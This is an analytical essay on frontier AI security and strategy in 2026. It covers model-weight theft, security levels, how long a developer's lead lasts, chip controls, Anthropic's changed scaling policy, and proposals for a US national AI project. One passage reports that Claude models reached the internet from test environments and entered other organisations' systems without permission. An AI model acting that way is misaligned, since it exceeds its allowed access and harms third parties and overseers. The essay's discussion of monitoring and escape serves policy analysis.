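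Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology, according to the Associated Press's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). OpenAI said it found the device within days of it being planted, traced it to the engineer with the help of its own models, and had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain what the engineer meant to do with the recordings. In November, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

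If the charge is true, the case shows that OpenAI could catch one insider quickly, but not how many others it has missed. It also points to the need to protect more than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, which staff can reveal in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A rival that stole only the weights would have a model that becomes outdated, but one that also had the know-how could build its successor. Know-how is harder to secure than files of weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Protecting it at the highest levels could require isolated workplaces, intensive vetting, limits on remote work and travel, and years of preparation.

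AI is changing how much protection each level gives. The table sorts attackers by the resources they had in 2024, when a group like Cathedral would have needed many skilled people to do what its agents did. If AI gives criminals abilities that only intelligence agencies used to have, defences designed for criminals will no longer stop them, and a company could become less secure even if its defences stay the same. Defenders have AI too, as OpenAI's investigation showed, but Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools faster, because defenders have to evaluate a tool, get approval and fit it into important systems before relying on it.

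### Why a company may not pay for it

The first drawback of tighter security is slower research. AI researchers work quickly partly because they can try ideas on the strongest models without asking anyone. If a company gave fewer people access or put the models on an isolated network, many researchers would have to wait or work through a restricted interface. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most, so a company can find a respected expert who thinks such a measure is unnecessary.

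Strict security would also make it harder to hire. A company at SL4 would ban unauthorised devices and occasionally test its employees' integrity. Nevo wants government agencies to develop background checks for people with sensitive access, which might require changes to employment law. Nuclear power plants already have rules like these, and a nuclear engineer can't avoid them by moving to another plant. But an AI researcher who dislikes vetting and travel limits can move to a competitor that has neither, and will take a good deal of know-how with them.

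Customers want the best model online at all hours, but Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. A developer could keep its newest model on an isolated network for research and sell an older one. This would protect the model that matters most to its lead, but the developer would lose revenue to any competitor that sells its newest model.

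Nevo gives two reasons why the market won't produce enough security. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Suppose, for example, that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and that a new security system would cut the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. The system is then worth $2 billion to the company and $20 billion to the world. If it costs $5 billion, the company would lose money by installing it, even though the world would be much better off. Competition makes the system even less worthwhile for the company, which would also lose sales while its engineers work more slowly.

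Companies have a strong interest in protecting models that were so expensive to build, which probably explains the progress they have made on security. But this interest gives them more reason to stop ordinary thieves than to stop a foreign intelligence service that would use the model for war or weapons and never compete for their customers.

Government could close part of this gap by requiring the same security of every developer, which would remove the disadvantage of going first, or by paying for it. Nevo recommends the second, starting with tools that nobody has to use yet. The government would fund research on secure hardware and software, build small test facilities, and then build full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and industry would help run them. This approach is appealing because developing the tools slows nobody down. In assumption-based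 planning, this is a hedging action. It covers only half of the problem, because somebody still has to decide when to start using the tools, and a company in a close race will have the same reasons as before to wait.

### One project or several

Aschenbrenner gave security as one of the main reasons for a single government project. A merger would give thieves fewer targets, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and let intelligence agencies concentrate on protecting one organisation. Companies would also no longer skimp on security to keep up with one another.

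As a rough illustration of how merging projects could reduce the risk of theft, suppose four companies have models of about equal strength, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights over some period. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so a merged project would be safer even with a 50% chance of theft. But the thefts are unlikely to be independent, because the companies share some software and hardware suppliers, and one weakness could expose them all. If a theft from one always meant a theft from all, the chance would be 20%, and a merged project would be safer only if its own risk were below that.

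Merging would also change the attackers' behaviour, because states reserve their greatest efforts for a few targets and a single project holding all of America's best models would be an obvious choice. A company that now has to withstand states' standard operations might then have to withstand their top-priority ones, which could raise the security it needs from SL4 to SL5. One successful theft could also yield the combined know-how of every company rather than one company's share.

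Merging therefore helps only if protection improves by more than the attacks do. That seems possible for a project that sells nothing to the public, works in purpose-built facilities and has the full help of the intelligence agencies, but unlikely for one that puts the companies' existing models and staff under a new name and keeps them in the same buildings. Secure buildings take years to complete, so a government that merged the companies first and secured them afterwards would create the most valuable target when it was least able to defend it. Having the facilities ready first would be safer, although it would not reduce the concentration of power.

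### Plans that need a weak spot

Although more security has seemed better so far, if somebody would pay for it, plans that rely on threats of sabotage need something different. The best-known version is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. They expect that a state that saw a rival about to gain control of the world through AI would disable the rival's project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by physical attack on its data centres. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

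They also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which leads to the difficulty Barnett and Scher raised, that security has to stop terrorists but let rival governments through. RAND's scale appears to offer a way to do both, at SL3 or SL4. SL3 should be enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups, while even SL4 should not be enough to stop a great power's top-priority operations.

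But the scale measures protection against theft, and a saboteur does not need to steal anything. A state could cut off a data centre's electricity or bomb the building without getting near the weights. A developer might therefore reach SL5 and still leave its rivals able to stop it, which makes the conflict between the two goals less severe. The conflict remains because the rivals also have to know when to act. To find out how close a project is to superintelligence, they need spies or an agreed way to inspect it, and the isolated, closely supervised workplaces that protect know-how would keep spies out. A government that couldn't see the project's progress might attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

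A rival with enough network access to spoil a training run may well have enough to copy the resulting model. Under a balance of power, that might be tolerable, since the rival would only catch up, but keeping the copy from terrorists would then depend on the rival country's security.

Nevo's programme is meant to protect American AI from sabotage as well as theft, so full success would remove the vulnerability that deterrence relies on. A government could not fully carry out both plans. It would have to decide which attackers it wants to be able to stop and tell its rivals what it decided, because rivals who saw that a project was about to become invulnerable would have a reason to attack it while they still could.

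The gap between terrorists and states may also close. If AI lets small groups do what only large agencies could do before, the security needed to stop terrorists will rise towards the level that stops governments. At some point there may be no level of security that keeps terrorists out but lets governments in. Deterrence would then have to rest on physical attack, which terrorists would find harder to imitate but which is much closer to war.

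## A lead long enough to spend on safety

Good security protects a lead from theft, but the plans also depend on the lead being long enough and the leader using it well. In the usual plan, a careful developer is the first to reach some dangerous capability, such as AI that can do most AI research without people. It then pauses or slows work on making its models more capable, and moves its staff and computers to safety work until a rival is about to catch up.

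In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggests that a lead of several months could let AI systems themselves do huge amounts of alignment research. If that research failed, the same systems could help produce strong demonstrations of the danger, which might persuade other developers to slow down too.

A few months is short for a research programme, but thousands of copies of an AI system could work on it day and night. Some of the work would still be hard to speed up, because researchers have to train a model before they can see how it behaves, and people have to check the results of a system they have no reason to trust yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, believing this could greatly reduce the chance that something goes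 seriously wrong.

### The smallest lead is the one that counts

The leading AI developer can spend only as much time on safety as its lead over the closest rival that will not also slow down. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only one month ahead of the next American company. If neither rival will slow down, the leader has one month. After that, the second American company will have the same dangerous capability, with whatever safeguards it has chosen.

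| What changes | Lead over the American rival | Lead over the Chinese rival | Time to spend on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 month | 8 months | 1 month |
| Chip controls set the Chinese developer back by 4 months | 1 month | 12 months | 1 month |
| The American rival slows down too | No longer matters | 8 months | 8 months |
| The Chinese developer steals the leader's weights | 1 month | Almost none | Almost none |

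The second row shows a problem for American policy, which has concentrated on the gap with China. Widening that gap gives the leading company no more time while another American company is a month behind. An agreement between the two American companies would give the leader seven more months, even if the gap with China stayed the same. That gap would then limit the leader's time, and chip controls would start to help.

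If the leader slows down instead of stopping, the same lead is spread over a longer period. At half its rival's pace, the leader keeps a one-month lead for two months before the rival catches up. But in those two months it makes as much progress as it would in one month at full speed, so it has delayed the more dangerous models by only one month.

A leading company would probably not use its whole lead for safety work, because it can't measure the lead exactly and could lose its position if its estimate is wrong by a few weeks. If it believes the lead is between two weeks and three months, it can count on only two weeks.

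How many months a lead lasts also depends on how fast rivals are moving. Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which describes an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A rival that doubled its pace in the same way would close an eight-month gap in four months. The leader's AI could do more research in each of those months, but the people checking its work would have half as much time.

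### How long the leads are

Public rankings suggest that the leading American companies are very close. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines the results of many tests into one index. In late October 2026 it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, 2026). Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which ranked third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). First place can change hands so quickly that one month is a generous estimate of any company's lead over the next.

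Rankings cover only the models that testers can use. Google had opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users when it took first place, and companies keep some models entirely to themselves. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased system, Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The top-ranked company might therefore be further ahead than the rankings show, or a competitor with an unreleased model might already have passed it.

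Secrecy protects a lead but also makes it hard to measure. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic's rivals presumably hide the same kind of information from Anthropic. If so, no company can be confident about how long it could slow down without losing its lead.

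China's best models are some months behind the best American ones, though the size of the gap depends partly on the date of the comparison. A developer that releases a major model every six months looks closest to the frontier just after a release, then seems to fall further behind until the next one, even if its researchers are making steady progress.

The right measure of a lead also depends on what the comparison is for. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why planners treat models as decisive while giving less weight to manufacturing, energy and alliances. Those are good questions about military power, but for safety a planner can ask more narrowly how long a rival would need to reach the capability that makes the leader want to stop. If that capability is automated AI research, a rival that is a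 year behind in general might be only two months behind there, and the leader should then plan around the two months.

### What shortens a lead

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms when the aim is to build a competitor.

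In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since the official's government wants to restrict distillation and Chinese developers would like credit for their own research.

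A developer can't distill a model it has no access to, so a company that keeps its best model for internal use guards against distillation as well as theft. But if the company uses the unreleased model to speed up its own research, it may reach the next dangerous capability sooner, with fewer outsiders aware of it.

Published methods help followers too. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and Google's competitors built products on it. Companies now publish less of their most valuable work, but researchers who change jobs still take their know-how, including knowledge of which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example.

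### What lengthens it

The clearest American advantage over China is in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers just two sites, so it doesn't show that China as a whole has only 7% of America's computing power.

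Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres outside China. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

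If that forecast is right, the rule could lengthen the American lead by several months. But the rule is only weeks old, and the forecast assumes a complete loss of access. The government may grant some licences, and some chips may get through illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December that people were probably smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

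The controls also give Chinese companies more reason to use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek says the chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, so the chips only partly replace Nvidia's.

### Does an advantage in computing power last?

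Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, which reduces the value of having more chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, believes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have usually been too high. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that "most" may not include Anthropic's strongest models, which may have used more.

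Better algorithms can quickly offset an advantage in chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power for training and learns of every improvement at the same time as the leader, it can match the leader's present model once algorithms are ten times as efficient. By a rough calculation, that takes log 10 ÷ log 6, or about 1.3 years. If AI speeds up research so much that two years of these gains arrive in one, algorithms become 36 times as efficient each year, and the same advantage lasts half as long.

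| Leader's advantage in training compute | Lead if efficiency rises 6-fold a year | Lead if it rises 36-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 8 months |
| 30 times | 23 months | 11 months |

The table makes the follower's position look better than it is, because a follower usually learns of improvements late. If the leader keeps a method secret for six months, the lead is up to six months longer. Many improvements also work best in very large training runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A follower with few chips would get less out of that technique even if the leader published it.

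Developers also need computing power to discover improvements, since they have to test ideas by running experiments. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

According to this formula, a rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the computing power would make discoveries at about 35% of the leader's pace. The rival would be even slower if AI systems did much of the research, because it would have fewer chips to run them on.

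Tadepalli uses the model to question METR's estimate that AI itself accounts for 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. If Anthropic did this, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up, and limits on research compute would slow a developer more than METR's estimate implies. The exponents are only a guess at how research works, though Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion does not depend on them.

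So an advantage in computing power lets the leader make discoveries faster, but the lead lasts only if the discoveries stay inside the company. The advantage helps less among American companies, because they can all buy Nvidia's chips and they hire from the same group of researchers.

### Would the leader slow down?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop in some circumstances, regardless of what its competitors did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

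Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

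Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, and they depend on its competitors. The July 2026 version of the policy covers two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
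- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match their safety measures and delay until it can.

"Highly capable" refers to AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If another American company were a month behind, as in the earlier example, the first promise would not apply. If that company were also careless about safety, the second would not apply either, so Anthropic has promised nothing about the case that worries safety planners most. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause. But planners can't rely on that freedom, because Anthropic would have it without any policy.

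The first promise also leaves much to Anthropic's judgement. "Significant" has no numerical definition, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its competitors is clear. Since companies hide their best models, that evidence may never be clear. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic issued four further versions between February and July.

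Anthropic's reasoning is sound but incomplete. A company with a one-month lead that stopped for six months would spend five of them behind, and it might have less influence over what happened next. A rigid promise can also distort judgement, because a company that must stop if it finds its model dangerous has a reason to avoid that finding. But the old promise gave employees, customers and competitors a standard to hold Anthropic to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. Such distrust makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because competitors would have to believe one another's promises.

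The February change is a bad sign for plans that depend on a careful leader. The company that had made the best-known promise to stop withdrew it before keeping it had required much sacrifice.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposes three steps, two of which are coordination among companies in democracies and coordination between governments. Anthropic commits by itself only to the other step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This access would let outsiders check whether Anthropic had slowed down, but would not oblige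 it to do so.

Pachocki has proposed "common limits" that each company could adopt on its own. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. The limits would rest partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model can predict and compress text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

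### A careful company at the frontier

In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which ends by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, and has weakened its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety led the effort, according to its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The centre published the statement the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The organisers cited the February change among their reasons (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

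The signatories agree that Anthropic's actions don't match its warnings, but they disagree about so much else that their agreement is little guide to what it should do instead. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known for arguing that AI should advance as fast as possible. Some run or helped found AI companies. The complaint that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair as a description of the February change, which the company announced along with its reasons. The charge that it is racing is harder to answer, since Amodei says AI is already starting to help build the next generation of AI at Anthropic.

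Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, agrees with the critics. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection, which would apply even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

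The argument for having a careful company at the frontier is that somebody will be there anyway. Karnofsky thinks that most of the people pushing AI forward have little or no concern about existential risk, so a cautious person who stays out of the business doesn't slow it much. A company that takes the risk more seriously than its competitors can earn money to spend on safety research, develop practices that others copy, and give cautious people experience that they later take into government or other companies. Bowman's *The Checklist* also depends on the careful developer staying near the frontier, because it plans for a surge of safety research using very capable AI, which a developer that had fallen far behind would not have when it needed it.

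Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, who owns a large stake in the company, but he is frank about the problems with helping an AI company. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's leaders are trustworthy. Until AI is dangerous enough to threaten human survival, the leaders can always argue that they must move fast and raise money now to do good later. He calls helping an AI company the riskiest of the playbook's four approaches and knows of no failsafe way to decide which leaders to trust.

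One of Karnofsky's reassurances has not held up well. He suggested that a careful company could avoid speeding up the race by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that the Claude models released in 2026 included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", in a post quoted under backslashN's Shortform. Each such release gives competitors a model to distill and a reason to hurry. Anthropic could reply that a company that always waits for others to go first will never have a lead to use for safety work. That is true, but it means the company has to choose between building that lead and keeping out of the race to release more advanced models.

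Whether a careful company helps depends mostly on whether it would actually slow down. The time available to a leader is its lead over the closest rival that won't slow down, so another company near the frontier doesn't reduce that time if it would stop when the leader stops. If it would carry on, it may be the rival that leaves the leader with only a month. Before February 2026, Anthropic's supporters could point to its written promise to stop. Now they have to rely more on their opinion of the people who run the company.

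A promise to slow down if named competitors do the same would be easier for Anthropic to keep than the one it dropped, because no company would fall behind the others by keeping it. Outside evaluators working inside each company could check that they had all slowed down. The companies can't arrange all of this alone, because agreements between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

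## A national project that is competent and can be trusted

If no company can slow down alone, a government could take over the work and set the pace for everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that no startup can handle superintelligence, and that leaving it to one would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

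### What the government would take over

Aschenbrenner expects officials in Washington to become frightened in about 2026 or 2027, perhaps because AI has helped a novice make a biological weapon or has hacked critical systems by itself. In his scenario, the leading companies then agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge. Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and the government guards the data centres. The project is running by 2027 or 2028 and builds superintelligence by 2030.

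The companies could stay private. Their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, and after the most dangerous period they could sell civilian versions of the technology, much as Boeing went from bombers to airliners. The government would keep the military uses and what Aschenbrenner calls a "sane chain of command".

He doesn't say who would be at the top of that chain. He thinks the country will need the project whichever administration is in office. He suggests that the Senate should confirm its key officials and that Congress should know about it, unlike the Manhattan Project, which the Roosevelt administration hid even from the vice president. He also asks how the project will be organised and how its checks and balances will work, and says hardly anyone has tried to answer these questions. Yet he thinks the project's competence may be the most important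 thing still undecided.

Apart from the steps that the project itself would carry out, Aschenbrenner's plan consists of little more than a forecast that officials will become alarmed. He is open about this, since his main claim is that the project will happen whether or not people like it. But a company or researcher who relies on the forecast needs a way to tell whether it is coming true.

Events in 2026 have tested part of it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. These look like a mild version of the autonomous hacking that was supposed to alarm Washington. President Trump responded on September 29 with the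 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have independent board members oversee it all. The accord is not legally binding, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". So the government had been warned and asked the companies to police themselves, which is almost the opposite of taking over.

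Aschenbrenner could reply that these incidents did too little damage to count. He points out that almost nobody in power took covid seriously in February 2020, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. His forecast also has until 2028 to come true. The accord is good evidence of how the administration reacts to small accidents, but weak evidence of what it would do after a disaster.

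### Seven ways for a project to fail

MIRI lists seven challenges that a US national project would have to overcome, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives examples of failure at each. The table's last column is an interpretation, not part of MIRI's list.

| Challenge | One way to fail | What success mostly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead over other countries | China overtakes the United States | Competence |
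| Keep dangerous AI away from terrorists | A model that can design biological weapons spreads | Competence |
| Avoid war | Russia threatens nuclear war if the project lets AI rapidly improve itself | Competence and restraint |
| Overcome limits of hardware and software | The project needs more computing power than the country owns | Competence and luck |
| Avoid building misaligned AI | Alignment turns out to be easy, but the project rushes and fails anyway | Competence and willingness to stop |
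| Turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other states | Superintelligence doesn't overcome nuclear deterrence | Competence and luck |
| Avoid a failure of governance | The people in charge use AI to seize power | Trustworthiness |

Failing at any of these would defeat the project, and some of them conflict. Hurrying protects the lead but makes misaligned AI more likely. AI strong enough to overpower other states could also overpower the country that built it.

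Competence and trustworthiness need separate checks. An honest but incompetent project might lose control of its AI. If the people in charge have bad aims, a competent project would be worse than an incompetent one, because it would be more likely to achieve them. Even a project that deserves trust can fail if people distrust it. MIRI's agenda lists, as one governance failure, a government that builds superintelligence but doesn't dare to use it because people fear the government would abuse the power.

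MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt instead, studies the project because it believes the US government may well attempt one.

### What Washington can do in 2026

A government would need legal authority before it could start such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defence and control who gets essential supplies. The government might use it to claim the necessary chips and prevent anyone outside the project from training a frontier model, without nationalising any company. The text of the act seems to allow this, but whether it would work in practice is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running, and the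 Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. A president who acted alone on AI might spend the critical months in similar litigation.

The project would also need far more money than anything in the present federal AI budget. MIRI estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. In today's economy of roughly $30 trillion, that would be about $150 billion a year. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), while overall federal funding for science was set to fall in 2027. Money is still probably the easiest gap to close, because Congress can provide large sums quickly, as private investors have just done for Anthropic.

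Skilled staff are harder to find. The main federal body that tests frontier AI is a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A project on the scale of Apollo would spend $10 million in about half an hour.

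Congress has shown some interest in enlarging the centre. In June the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill to authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Even the larger sum would pay for a body that examines other people's models, not one that builds its own.

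The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since, Bennet reported in July in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

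The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the federal effort that sounds most like a national project. It brings together government laboratories, their supercomputers and their data to speed up scientific research with AI. Other agencies have since joined, including NIST (2026), which is contributing through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. The mission gives the government experience of running large computers and working with AI companies. But an agency that is good at using AI for science may be poor at training frontier models or keeping them under control.

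A national project would also need its researchers to have security clearances. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The government already vets people for nuclear and intelligence work, but a full clearance ordinarily requires American citizenship, and many of the best AI researchers come from abroad. Officials would have to change the rules, keep some of these researchers away from the most important work, or lose them. Losing them might benefit a foreign competitor.

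Somebody must also judge the evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the project's own researchers argue that their next model cannot escape and submit thousands of pages of test results. An official who lacks the skill to find flaws in the argument can only trust the researchers or refuse arbitrarily. CAISSI is the obvious place to look for that skill. The administration hasn't explained how it will check whether companies keep even the voluntary promises in the accord.

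The hardest task may be deciding to stop. Aschenbrenner imagines a case where the alignment tests are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports say that China has stolen the weights. Nobody in the federal government now has the job of making that decision. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, led by the heads of national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel office. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Trump asked it to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. His announcement gave no rule for when those two aims conflict, which is when a decision to stop would be needed.

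### The dispute with Anthropic

The administration's most serious clash with an AI company this year was over who decides how the military may use a model. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, while Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

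Both sides had principled arguments. Anthropic objected to uses it thought were unsafe or dangerous to democracy. The Pentagon could answer that voters elect governments, not AI companies, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military decisions. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a CEO should not control superintelligence any more than a CEO should control the nuclear arsenal.

The episode is discouraging evidence about the government's competence, because the government tried to cut itself off from one of the best models available to win an argument about contract terms. A national project would need that company's researchers to cooperate for years, and a government can't easily order talented people to have good ideas the way it can order a company to deliver chips or software.

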